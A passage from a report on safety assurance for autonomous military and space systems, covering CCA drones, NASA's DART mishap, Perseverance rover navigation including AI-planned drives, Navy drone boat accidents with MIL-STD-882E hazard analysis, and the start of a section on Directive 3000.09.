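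Jensen's list shows a limit of the two-layer design. The flight layer can block a turn that would overstress the wings, but it may not detect anything wrong with a turn into the path of a crewed fighter. If the mission layer is responsible for avoiding other aircraft, an update can damage that ability even though the flight layer has not changed. The design provides run-time assurance against collisions only if something outside the mission layer tracks nearby aircraft and can override that layer. Jensen hopes operators will eventually be able to report a problem after one flight and receive new software the next morning. With updates that frequent, an independent override would matter far more than the previous day's test results.

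The programme's most serious mishap so far came from the flight layer, which is supposed to be the trustworthy one. On 6 April 2026 a prototype FQ-42 crashed shortly after take-off near a desert airport in California. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) says the autopilot miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, causing the crash. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* explains that the autopilot is part of the flight layer and separate from the "AI pilot". General Atomics changed the software, and flights resumed after about six weeks.

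A monitor on the mission layer could not have prevented this crash. According to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, the fault arose in a newly designed, high-performance autopilot. The Simplex design assumes that the trusted part is simple and thoroughly verified, but a new autopilot for a fighter jet is neither simple nor well tried, even if it is called flight autonomy.

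After the crash, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme, argued in Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight* that the Air Force is accepting risk in testing instead of in operations. The argument is reasonable for an uncrewed prototype over empty desert, where a crash costs money and reveals a fault. It is weaker when production starts before testing is complete, as the Air Force plans. The Air Force's briefing, *Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, lists "tailored airworthiness" and "risk tolerant flight test" among the programme's methods and says of the schedule that "concurrency is expected". Correcting a software fault found late is fairly cheap across 150 aircraft, but adding a missing sensor that a collision monitor needs would be much more expensive.

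Testing has moved quickly since the crash. The FQ-44 prototype took part in a live-fire test in July, and the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that only a human operator may decide to release a weapon. In October, an F-22 pilot directed an FQ-44 prototype in flight, according to *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026). On 1 December, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reported that an FQ-42 prototype had fired a missile from its internal weapons bay at a digital target over the Mojave Desert.

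These tests show that the aircraft can carry out important parts of its mission, but they used a digital target in secluded airspace, and a crowded battle would be very different. In an earlier demonstration, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to command a stand-in drone over a data link and received reports on what it was doing. Jensen says that managing other aircraft in this way is mentally demanding, although better autonomy should reduce the burden. Until it does, an F-22 pilot in a fight will have little attention for catching a CCA's mistakes, so the CCA's collision and airspace limits have to work without the pilot's help.

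## Mars rovers and the DART spacecraft: supervision when no one can intervene in time

In April 2005 a NASA spacecraft called DART (Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology) approached a satellite without help from the ground and ran into it. Controllers could see that something was wrong, but the designers had given DART no way to receive commands. People also can't intervene in time while the Mars rover Perseverance is driving, because radio signals take too long to reach it. The rover has steered itself over most of a 45-kilometre journey. People set its goals and limits beforehand and check the results afterwards, and the rover stops and waits when its software finds no safe path.

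### How DART hit its target

DART's target was MUBLCOM, an older satellite that was still working. According to NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*, DART was to approach by comparing GPS readings from the two spacecraft. Within 500 metres, a laser sensor would measure the direction to MUBLCOM, and within 200 metres it would also measure the distance.

DART's computer kept a running estimate of its position and speed and compared it with the sensor readings. If the two differed too much, the computer discarded the estimate and started again from the main GPS receiver's data. But that receiver's velocity reading was wrong by about 0.6 metres per second, so each new estimate began with an error and drifted until the computer reset again, about every three minutes. The thrusters kept firing in response to the bad data and used far more propellant than planned.

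A setting called the gain, which controls how strongly each measurement corrects the estimate, could have ended this cycle. In a simplified version, the computer takes one measurement a second and corrects only its position:

new estimate = predicted position + K × (measured position − predicted position)

If the velocity is wrong by b metres per second and the gain is K, the gap between prediction and measurement grows towards b/K metres. With b at 0.6, the gap levels off at 6 metres if K is 0.1. If K is 0.01, the gap grows towards 60 metres and would pass a reset limit of 50 metres after about three minutes. These settings are only illustrative, but DART's engineers did lower the gain shortly before launch. Under schedule pressure, they did not test the change on the flight hardware and software. Investigators later showed that the original gain would have stopped the cycle of resets.

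Simulations before the flight had missed the problem because the simulated receiver measured velocity perfectly. Most of the team thought the software did not use that reading, so nobody saw a need to model its error. The specification allowed the velocity to be wrong by up to 2 metres per second, but the software could not handle an error of less than a third of that, so the navigation failed even though the reading was within specification.

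A second design fault led to the collision. DART was supposed to start measuring distance by laser after flying through an imaginary sphere 200 metres behind MUBLCOM. The sphere had a radius of only 6.3 metres, and DART missed it by less than two metres. The laser kept supplying an accurate direction, so DART steered straight at the satellite without measuring how far away it was.

DART's collision-avoidance software activated 83 seconds before impact. If DART was closing at its final speed of 1.5 metres per second, it had about 125 metres left to turn away. But the software used the same faulty navigation data as the guidance system. At the moment of impact, the computer calculated that MUBLCOM was 130 metres away and moving away. NASA's investigators recommended that future spacecraft of this kind have completely independent sensors for avoiding collisions. They also found that DART's failure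 analysis had considered only navigation parts that stopped working, leaving out those that kept running but performed poorly.

Both spacecraft survived, and MUBLCOM returned to service. DART met none of its 14 objectives for close-range flight. Its computer had also overestimated how fast the spacecraft was using its manoeuvring gas, so DART ended its mission after about 11 hours instead of 24, with 30 percent of the gas unused.

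The chief investigator, Scott Croomes, told reporters that there was "not one single cause" of the accident (SpaceNews, 2006). That fairly describes how it began, but a command link might have stopped it whatever the cause. DART was orbiting Earth, where radio delay is negligible, and controllers had noticed the navigation trouble before the close approach. The designers considered the lack of a link consistent with demonstrating autonomy. However, an abort command would not have spoiled the demonstration, because DART would still have flown itself unless controllers used the command.

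### How Perseverance finds its way

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) operates Perseverance, which landed on Mars in February 2021. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) gives the planet's average distance from Earth as 225 million kilometres. At that distance, a signal takes about 12.5 minutes each way. At its top speed of 4.2 centimetres per second, the rover could drive 63 metres between sending a picture of a hazard and receiving an order to stop.

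People therefore do their part before the drive. Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues (2023), in *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign*, describe how planners choose a route from orbital images and place waypoints up to about 120 metres apart. The rover's self-driving software, AutoNav, finds the way between them:

1. The cameras take a pair of pictures about every metre, usually while the rover is moving.
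2. The computer compares the two views to measure distances and builds a map of the ground's height.
3. It ranks possible paths towards the next waypoint.
4. Starting with the best-ranked paths, it checks whether the rover can follow them safely, and continues down the list until one passes.
5. As the rover drives, it compares successive pictures to measure how far it has really moved, a technique called visual odometry.

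Visual odometry matters because wheels slip. If the wheels turn far enough to cover ten metres but the pictures show that the rover moved only five, the slip is 50 percent. The rover stops when slip exceeds a limit the planners set.

The check in step 4 uses much more computing power than the ranking. *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* studies better ways to rank the paths, so that the computer finds a safe one sooner. Ranking is a good place for a learned component because the separate safety check still has to approve the path, even if a bad ranking wastes time.

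AutoNav assesses only the shape of the ground. According to NASA, it detects large rocks and steep slopes but not sand, so planners mark sandy areas and other hidden hazards as "keep-out zones". The software's rules can also omit visible hazards. On the older rover Curiosity, AutoNav did not avoid the small, sharp rocks that were puncturing the wheels, and NASA engineers restricted its use.

How much of Perseverance's driving counts as autonomous depends on the definition. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) reports that the rover has used AutoNav to evaluate the terrain for more than 90 percent of its distance, compared with about 5 percent for the rovers that landed in 2004. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that, up to December 2025, Perseverance steered around obstacles by itself for 75 percent of its distance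 and followed a path sent from Earth for 23 percent. The higher figure probably includes stretches where the rover mapped the ground while following a human-made path, so the 75 percent figure is the better measure of how much of the distance it chose its own way.

### Stopping, and what happens when a machine can't

In March 2022 Perseverance was on the third day of a weekend plan, heading for a gap between two craters that planners had marked as keep-out zones. The uncertainty in the rover's estimated position grows as it drives. After 470 metres, its software could not find a path that was sure to avoid both zones, so the rover stopped. In a 30-metre gap, for example, a possible position error of 12 metres to either side leaves only 6 metres that are safe to aim for, and an error of 15 metres leaves none.

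Rankin and colleagues write that the planners had anticipated this stop. After a drive, an analyst normally checks for faults, confirms that all six wheels are on the ground and looks for nearby hazards before giving a "go" for more driving. In the month-long campaign that included this drive, the analysts gave only one "no-go", after a software bug reset the computer mid-drive.

Stops also give people time to decide whether a limit is too strict. In late 2024 the rover crossed 75 metres of ground so bland that visual odometry could not find enough features to track. The technique had worked 99.83 percent of the time over the whole mission, but this short stretch caused 42 percent of all its failures, and two drives ended early. For the next drive, planners let the rover continue as long as visual odometry succeeded once every 20 metres. They knew the rover could still free itself after turning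 its wheels for 20 metres without moving forward, and the ground there was firm.

Bland ground had a much worse effect on Ingenuity, the small helicopter that travelled to Mars with Perseverance. It too navigated by tracking features in pictures of the ground. On 18 January 2024, during its 72nd flight, it was over smooth sand ripples, and NASA engineers later concluded that its navigation had most likely found too few features to follow. A helicopter that loses track of its motion still has to land, but it needs to know that motion to land safely. Ingenuity probably hit the ground while moving sideways too fast, which broke its rotor blades. It never flew again, although Maimone and colleagues report that it stayed in contact with Perseverance until November 2024.

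### Releasing new abilities in stages

Perseverance began with cautious limits, including one that kept AutoNav from climbing slopes steeper than 16 degrees. That figure was based on how a test version of Curiosity had performed in pure sand on Earth. According to NASA, the rover drove 167 metres with AutoNav in September 2021, after first driving 8 metres to build a map. By spring 2022 it was driving more than 200 metres on most days of the campaign that Rankin and colleagues describe.

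The 16-degree limit suited the crater floor, but in spring 2024 steeper and rockier ground prevented the use of AutoNav for two months. Engineers ran many randomised simulations to check that looser limits would not harm overall performance. They also wrote 14 changes to the driving software, but before they could finish testing them, JPL took wheel motors from its full-scale test rover for a durability study.

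The project installed the new software in August 2025 anyway. Engineers had first tested the changes that could not be switched off, and they kept the other new features disabled until those passed their own tests. This is a reasonable compromise if the disabled features really have no effect. A team can be wrong about what affects its software, as most of DART's team was when it believed the software did not use the velocity reading.

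Perseverance can now work out where it is by comparing its pictures with an orbital map, which addresses the problem that stopped it between the craters. It first completed the full procedure on Mars in February 2026. The calculation runs on a fast commercial processor whose memory has developed faults, so the rover repeats it and accepts a position only if two results agree to within about 10 centimetres. In the February test, the first attempt failed and the next two agreed. Repeating the calculation is a good defence against random memory errors, but it would not reveal a mistake in the map, because every run uses the same one.

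JPL has also given the rover some control over its schedule. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) describes a planner that has run on board since October 2023. Each activity previously had a fixed time, but the planner adjusts the schedule to conditions on Mars and to how long activities actually take. This has raised the rover's scientific productivity by more than 10 percent, according to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026).

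### The drives planned by a generative model

Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December. JPL had planned both routes with Anthropic's Claude, a generative AI model that can interpret images as well as text. The model ran on Earth and did the planners' job of choosing waypoints, but it did not steer the rover.

The model analysed orbital images and slope data, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* says the model built the path from ten-metre segments, critiqued and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. Engineers had first given it data and experience from years of driving.

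Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through JPL's "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables. JPL says this was to make sure the commands were compatible with the rover's software. Anthropic says the simulation also checked the rover's predicted positions and looked for hazards. It could detect a sand trap only if its map of the ground included one.

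Engineers also reviewed the route. Anthropic reports that they made only minor changes. In its one example, the drivers divided the route more precisely at a narrow corridor because pictures taken from the ground, which the model had not seen, showed the sand ripples on both sides more clearly than the orbital images did. JPL writes that the model used the same imagery and data as human planners, but Anthropic's more specific account suggests that the planners had better information, at least at this point on the route.

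This small correction matters because it concerned sand, which AutoNav does not recognise. Sand can trap a rover permanently, as it did Spirit in 2009. AutoNav would probably have steered around a boulder if the model had sent the rover towards one, but the main protections against sand were the planners' review and the limit on wheel slip.

Two successful drives are also very little evidence of reliability. Even if both plans had gone to Mars unchanged, two successes in two attempts would show only that the success rate is at least 22 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Engineers expect the method to halve route-planning time, according to Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the result. The saving is worthwhile if it comes from drawing the route, but reviewing the route less carefully to save time would weaken the protection against sand. Reviewers who see one good plan after another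 may start to check less, as Patriot operators did with their system.

AI planning does not seem to have become routine in 2026. In its October account of the distance record, JPL still says that rover planners on Earth select the waypoints.

### Where planning and review are enough

Perseverance loses little by stopping unnecessarily. NASA has extended the mission to about the end of 2028, roughly 800 Martian days from October 2026. If a needless stop wastes one day and a mission-ending accident would waste all 800, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance that driving on would cause such an accident exceeds one in 800. If the rover could last well beyond 2028, an even smaller chance would justify a stop.

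If DART had switched off its thrusters, it would have kept drifting towards MUBLCOM. To make itself safe it had to move away, which is harder without good navigation data. But DART knew the direction to the satellite accurately, so it might have been enough to program it to back off if the laser had not started measuring distance by a set time.

A rover's slip limit has to stop it while it can still back out of the sand. Once its wheels have dug in deep, stopping no longer helps, and people on Earth may not be able to free it.

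Supervising by review also takes a lot of skilled work. Maimone and colleagues report that 25 people left the rover's driving and arm operations team between September 2024 and December 2025, and that JPL could replace only 40 percent of them because of budget cuts. Tests of the new driving features were still unfinished.

Reviewers can also fall behind the rover. During a three-day, 700-metre drive in 2022, planners extended the route each day without knowing where the previous day's drive had ended. Reviewers also see only some of the rover's pictures. A 200-metre drive produces more than 250 megabytes of them, and the team usually samples only every fifth pair, plus the last few. After certain faults, the rover automatically selects the final pictures to send to Earth. Reviewers are therefore likely to learn more about a drive that stopped early than about a close call on a drive that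 finished.

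## Navy drone boats: hazard analysis and testing before fielding

Unlike the Perseverance rover on Mars, the US Navy's drone boats can hurt people, because they share the water with yachts, fishing boats and the crews who tow and launch them. In the summer of 2025, two Navy tests off California ended in accidents. In June, a drone boat capsized a support boat and threw its captain into the harbour. In July, another drove over the deck of a stalled drone boat. Fourteen months later, the Navy ordered 30 much larger vessels, some of them more than 180 feet long.

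The Pentagon's 2012 system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, describes how a program should find such hazards before exposing anyone to them. Its rules for software become stricter as the software gains more control.

### The two accidents

The Navy has confirmed the outline of the June accident. According to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a support boat was towing a drone boat out of Channel Islands Harbor on the afternoon of 23 June. A Navy spokesperson said the drone boat received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on", accelerated past the support boat and capsized it. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. The Navy held a safety stand-down and said it was adding safety procedures.

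The Navy did not say whether a person or a technical fault had sent the command. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) states that a human participant sent it. The Navy's wording does not settle this, because a program can also send a command that nobody intended. The Navy also would not confirm who made the drone. Four unnamed people told Reuters that BlackSea Technologies had built it, in a report that Dawn published as *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025).

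Reuters obtained and verified video of the July collision. A grey boat sits still while a black one approaches fast from its starboard side, hits a wave, rides up over the grey boat's foredeck and appears to carry on. The grey boat was probably Saronic's Corsair and the black one BlackSea's GARC. Reuters reports that officials were trying to fix a software fault on the stalled boat when the other hit it. The video does not show whether the moving boat had detected the grey boat, or whether a person or a program was steering.

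The public explanation of the causes comes from one unnamed person with direct knowledge of the matter, who told Reuters that both accidents involved software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and outside autonomy software. Two other unnamed people said that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit had since paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied software to control some of the boats. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. The pause does not show that L3Harris's software caused either accident, because a customer might pause a contract while still looking for a fault.

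The account is plausible because hazards often go unnoticed where two companies' products connect. For example, an outside program might send a throttle setting ten times a second, and the boat might keep following the last setting if the messages stop. The program's developers may have assumed that the boat would stop instead. Both products meet their own specifications, but the boat can continue at full speed after losing contact. Testing each product separately would miss this kind of fault. Nobody has reported that this happened off California.

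### Grading the hazard

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the full text of MIL-STD-882E, divides the work into eight steps:

1. Write down how the program will manage hazards.
2. Identify the hazards.
3. Assess the risk from each one.
4. Identify ways to reduce it.
5. Choose measures and carry them out.
6. Check that the measures are in place and that they work.
7. Have the right official accept the remaining risk.
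8. Keep tracking hazards for as long as the system is in use.

A small drone boat steering itself out of a busy harbour might fail to detect a kayaker. Engineers grade the severity of that hazard by the worst result it could have. "Catastrophic" covers a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. "Critical" covers a permanent partial disability, injuries that could put three or more people in hospital, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million. The lower grades, "marginal" and "negligible", cover lesser injuries and losses. Hitting a kayaker could kill them, so this hazard would be catastrophic even if the first kayaker hit swam away unhurt, much as the captain did in June.

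The next question is how likely the accident is. Suppose the boat leaves harbour 500 times in its life, hits a kayaker once in 100,000 trips, and kills the kayaker in one collision out of ten. The chance that it kills someone during its life is

500 × 1/100,000 × 1/10 = 1 in 2,000

That fits the standard's description of "remote", which means unlikely but possible in the life of one item. Combining the two grades gives the level of risk:

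| Probability in the life of one boat | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (likely to occur often) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (several times) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (likely at some time) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (unlikely but possible) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (so unlikely that it may never occur) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

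The kayak hazard is therefore a serious risk. A catastrophic hazard never drops below medium unless engineers eliminate it altogether.

The standard describes each probability level for a whole fleet as well as for one item. This matters for cheap boats that the Navy buys in large numbers, because the chance of at least one death rises with the number of boats even if the risk per boat stays the same. For boats like this one, that chance is about 5 percent with 100 boats and 39 percent with 1,000. BlackSea had delivered more than 100 GARCs by August 2025, according to The Maritime Executive.

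### How much checking the software needs

The figure of one collision in 100,000 trips was invented, and a real program would struggle to replace it with a better one. Whether the boat sees the kayaker depends mostly on software. The standard's approach to software is based on whether anything else can prevent the accident if the software makes a mistake. Like civil aviation's rules, it does not rely on failure rates for software.

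The answer puts each software function in one of five control categories. Category and severity together give a criticality index from 1, the most demanding, to 5:

| Software control category | What can stop a mistake | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Nothing can be relied on to step in | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | An operator or independent mechanism has time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
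| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Someone or something else must complete the command, and there are independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | The software informs an operator, who need not act to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Not applicable | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 4, the program only has to run safety-specific tests. Index 3 requires deeper tests and an analysis of the software's requirements and architecture (how its main parts fit together). Index 2 adds an analysis of the detailed design, and index 1 adds an analysis of the code.

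At 25 knots, the harbour boat covers 100 metres in under eight seconds. If a kayak becomes visible only at that distance, an operator on shore has little chance of noticing it and stopping the boat, so the steering software belongs in category 1. At 5 knots the operator has 39 seconds, which might justify category 2. The index is 1 in both cases because the hazard is catastrophic, so the program must still analyse the code even if a remote operator can stop the boat.

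That strictness is sensible given the Patriot shootdowns. Category 3 requires redundant sources of safety information as well as human control, and the crew that shot down the Tornado had almost nothing except the computer's own label. Although a soldier had to authorise each launch in semi-automatic mode, that approval would not have qualified the software for a lighter inspection under this scheme.

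A neural network does not fit index 1 well, because an analysis of the code leaves out the network's weights. A program office could analyse only the conventional code and call the task complete, which would satisfy the wording but miss most of the danger. If the office records the task as incomplete, the software's contribution counts as a high risk under the standard, and the program manager must either pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of the risk. The missing work may not be possible for a learned component, so seeking acceptance is more honest, and it would at least bring the problem to a senior official.

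### Reducing the risk

MIL-STD-882E ranks ways of reducing risk from most to least effective. For the harbour boat, they might be:

- eliminate the hazard by towing the boat out to open water with its engine disabled;
- change the design, for instance with a governor that holds the boat to 5 knots in harbour;
- add a safety device, such as a separate radar that cuts the throttle when something is close ahead;
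- add a warning, such as a horn that sounds whenever the boat moves by itself;
- rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

The top option removes the risk to kayakers, but if "disabled" means only that nobody intends to start the engine, it introduces the hazard that capsized the support boat in June. A physical disconnection would address both hazards. The standard includes a warning to programs about measures that solve one problem and create another.

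It also says that programs should avoid relying on procedures and training alone for critical or catastrophic hazards. After the June accident, the only remedy the Navy described publicly was "additional safety procedures", which are at the bottom of the list. The Navy may also have changed the boats. If it did not, safety during the next tow depends on people remembering the procedures, much as the Predator at Nogales depended on its pilot remembering a checklist.

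The official who accepts the risk of a test accepts it only for that event and that version of the hardware and software. For serious and high risks, a representative of the users must also agree. In a harbour test, this representative would come from the command responsible for the people and equipment involved. Nobody represents members of the public who may be nearby, such as passing kayakers, which is a good reason to keep early trials away from public water.

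By default, the standard does not require the analysis the California boats may have needed most, a full hazard analysis of several systems working together. Only its definitions and general requirements are compulsory unless a contract names further tasks, and this analysis is a separate, optional task. The general requirements do make programs re-examine older software when they connect it to other systems. But BlackSea and L3Harris could each have done everything their contracts required without anyone analysing the combination, so the Navy, as their common buyer, has to order that analysis. A 2025 defence law requires the Navy to set standards for connecting maritime drones and, where possible, to publish them, according to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1031*. Shared standards help software from different developers interpret each other's messages. But unless they also specify what a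 boat should do when messages cease, they will not reveal that one developer expects it to stop and the other expects it to carry on.

### What the newer test guidance adds

MIL-STD-882E specifies how much checking a program should do but gives little guidance on how to check an autonomous system. The Pentagon's 2025 guidebook covers this for developmental testing, in which engineers look for faults while they can still change the design, and its 2024 manual covers it for operational testing.

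The guidebook encourages testers to record what the software perceived and decided as well as what the vehicle did. After a collision like the one in July, such a record could show whether the moving boat failed to detect the stalled one, detected it but predicted that it would move away, or had its avoidance software switched off. These faults look identical on video but need different repairs. The guidebook also recommends combining simulation with live trials and setting run-time limits on software that testers cannot fully examine.

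The main added requirement for learned components is that testers know what the training data covered. Suppose a developer trains a boat's vision network on images from a Southern California harbour in summer. A trial in the same harbour in August mostly repeats conditions the network has already learned. A trial with fog, low winter sun and the small floats that mark crab traps would be a much better test. Testing also has to continue with each update after the Navy accepts the boat.

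This guidance would have little effect on a program that has already decided how many boats to buy and when. It is most useful if the contract gives testers access to the boat's internal records from the start.

### The 2026 trials

On 29 May 2026 the U.S. Navy chose seven companies to demonstrate medium uncrewed vessels at sea (U.S. Navy, 2026). It offered $15 million and a chance at a production contract to each company whose vessel passed. The Navy had asked for a vessel that could carry up to 25 metric tons of cargo for 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots, in waves of up to about eight feet, according to The Maritime Executive's *Prototype Warfare* (2026). It wanted designs that companies had largely developed already, so the companies carried much of the risk.

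Four months later the Navy ordered ten vessels each from Saronic, HII and Galliano Marine Services, at an average of $40 million per vessel. Naval Today's *US Navy plans 30 new medium unmanned surface vessels* (2026) reports that the trials tested how well each vessel perceived its surroundings, followed the international rules for preventing collisions, and completed a long mission. The first deliveries are due by the end of September 2027. Three other companies, Leidos, PacMar and Sea Machines, will receive the $15 million without a production order. The Naval Today article does not mention the seventh company, Birdon, but *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M* (Ceder, 2026) reports that Birdon also completed the trials.

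These were the right things to test, but a list of companies that passed is little evidence of how reliable or safe their vessels are. Neither report gives the number of encounters with other ships, how often a person had to take over, or what broke. Testing the collision rules alone could take a long time. A vessel may meet another head-on, overtake it, or cross its path from either side. Testing those four encounters in three sea states, by day and night, and with one to three other ships takes 72 trials without repeating any. The rules also leave a lot to judgment, such as how early a turn must begin to count as "ample time". They require a vessel under way to keep clear of one that cannot manoeuvre, so every trial should include a stalled boat.

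Endurance raises a similar problem. A voyage of 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots takes 100 hours, and completing one without a breakdown would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the vessel averages at least about 33 hours between failures. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* lists engine reliability on ocean crossings among the issues that Congress has followed for years. A clogged fuel filter can end a drone vessel's voyage because there are no engineers aboard to replace it, as there would be on a crewed ship.

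The Navy is already deploying drone boats without waiting for the new vessels. In October, *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats* (Seck, 2026) reported that one of the Navy's existing drone boats was on its first deployment.

### Operating without a link

In May 2026 the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* proposed that the Navy ensure its uncrewed surface vessels can operate autonomously when communications, positioning, navigation and timing signals are degraded or unavailable, such as when an enemy jams them. Defense One's *House lawmakers want the Navy to deploy drone boats faster* (2026) describes this as a duty to certify the boats, and quotes wording that covers "denied, degraded, intermittent, or limited" communications. The provision has remained in later drafts, and is Section 226 of the U.S. House of Representatives'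 *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), in a text dated 8 December.

The requirement makes military sense because a boat that needs constant instructions is useless against an enemy with a jammer. But a remote operator who could have stopped the boat in time cannot do so without a link, so software that was in category 2 moves to category 1 unless the boat has an independent safety mechanism. For a critical hazard, this raises the index from 2 to 1 and adds an analysis of the code. A program that assesses its boat only with a working link will therefore check the software too little for the conditions Congress has in mind.

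Losing satellite navigation adds to the danger. If a boat misjudges its speed over the seabed by half a knot, its estimated position will be off by five nautical miles after ten hours. Its radar can still detect other ships, but it can no longer rely on its chart to locate rocks. Stopping can also be dangerous, since the boat that stalled in July became an obstacle for the next one.

The committee's bill would separately require the Navy to certify to Congress, before accepting an uncrewed surface vessel, that it had worked out how to operate and employ the vessel. The certification would not cover safety, but it would help testers, who cannot choose realistic conditions until they know what the vessel is for.

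### How fast to field them

GAO thinks the Navy has been too slow. Its June 2026 audit, a public summary of a classified report from March 2025, draws on interviews with more than 200 officials. The auditors found that changes in leadership and priorities had held back investment, and that drones competed for money with ships and submarines. The Navy had also fixed the requirements for its largest drone vessels at the start, which in GAO's experience leads to long delays and outdated products. GAO recommended building in short cycles instead, testing each version and revising the requirements in response.

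The Navy agreed with GAO's three recommendations and has since put its drone programs under a single acquisition executive, but GAO still lists all three recommendations as open. The audit covers management and does not assess whether the boats are safe, though one finding is relevant to safety. Officials said that unclear responsibilities caused confusion, and a hazard that arises between two companies' products is easy to neglect if nobody knows who is responsible for it.

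Early trials at sea can do more than save time. In *Prototype Warfare*, Josh Richards argues that a prototype lets sailors discover whether the Navy has asked for the right thing. This check, called validation, is hard to do on paper. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, similarly told Reuters after the 2025 accidents that the Navy would have to adapt its tactics as it learned what the boats could and could not do. On this view, the July collision taught the Navy something useful with little harm. It damaged equipment but endangered nobody on board, and it exposed a problem that might otherwise have appeared in a war.

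T.X. Hammes of the Atlantic Council, another think tank, was more uneasy. He told Reuters that the Navy was used to taking years to make decisions and "now suddenly you're asking them to move fast". The danger is that the Navy will shorten the schedule without replacing the evidence the slower process produced. The order for 30 vessels came four months after the Navy chose the contestants. The House committee's bill also asked for a plan to speed up purchases of small commercial boats.

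Early failures improve a system only if they are survivable, someone records the cause, and the design changes as a result. The July collision was survivable because both boats were empty, but the June accident could easily have drowned the captain. The Navy can accept collisions between empty boats in a closed test area, and it probably should do more of this testing. It should finish the hazard analysis before anyone tows, refuels or boards one of the boats.

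The medium vessels need more caution than the small ones. A 190-foot vessel moving at 25 knots endangers the crew of any fishing boat in its path, and the loss of the vessel alone, at $40 million, would count as catastrophic under the Pentagon's own standard. The head of the Navy has praised the medium vessels because commanders can put them at risk without unnecessarily risking sailors, but this protects only the sailors who would otherwise be aboard. A sensible way to keep fielding the vessels quickly would be to release them in stages, starting in open water with a crewed escort, and to make each further step depend on published counts of hours run, encounters handled and human takeovers.

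## Directive 3000.09: human judgment and review for autonomous weapons

An unarmed drone boat is dangerous mainly because it can hit things. If the Navy arms it, the boat also comes under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on weapons that find or attack targets with some independence. The policy dates from 2012, and its current version took effect in January 2023. It sets conditions on how the armed services design and test such weapons, and on who must approve them. According to the Congressional Research Service, it does not prohibit developing or using them, although news reports have often described it as a ban on weapons that choose their own targets.

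In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, and a Senate committee voted to write much of it into law.

### Who selects the target

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon, such as Patriot in its automatic mode, is an autonomous weapon that lets an operator step in and end the attack before it does unacceptable damage.

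The Pentagon's distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons depends on whether a person picks the targets, not on how sophisticated the software is. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, detects and destroys enemy radars, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. A far more advanced drone is semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets a person has picked.

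Weapons that can operate either autonomously or semi-autonomously are hard to classify. Anduril's Altius drones, for example, can recognise and track targets, and the company has advertised them as having an operator "on the loop". But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether to attack each target. Just Security concludes that the drone could be an autonomous weapon but reportedly operates as a semi-autonomous one.

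This distinction matters because a semi-autonomous weapon does not need senior approval, provided it has no mode in which it is *intended* to work autonomously. Two identical drones can therefore fall into different classes, and a changed setting or a new order could move a drone between classes. The directive bars commanders from using or modifying an exempt weapon beyond its exemption without approval. The rule is sensible, but it depends on people noticing, in the middle of a war, that they have exceeded the exemption.

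The directive exempts some machines and weapons, including cyber capabilities, mines, and munitions that an operator steers by hand. It also exempts unarmed platforms, whether or not they are autonomous. A drone that only finds targets and reports them is exempt, even if another aircraft fires on its report. An unarmed boat is also exempt, even though it could hit a kayak. If the Navy later fits that boat with missiles, the directive will apply to software that engineers may have designed and tested years earlier under other rules.

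### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

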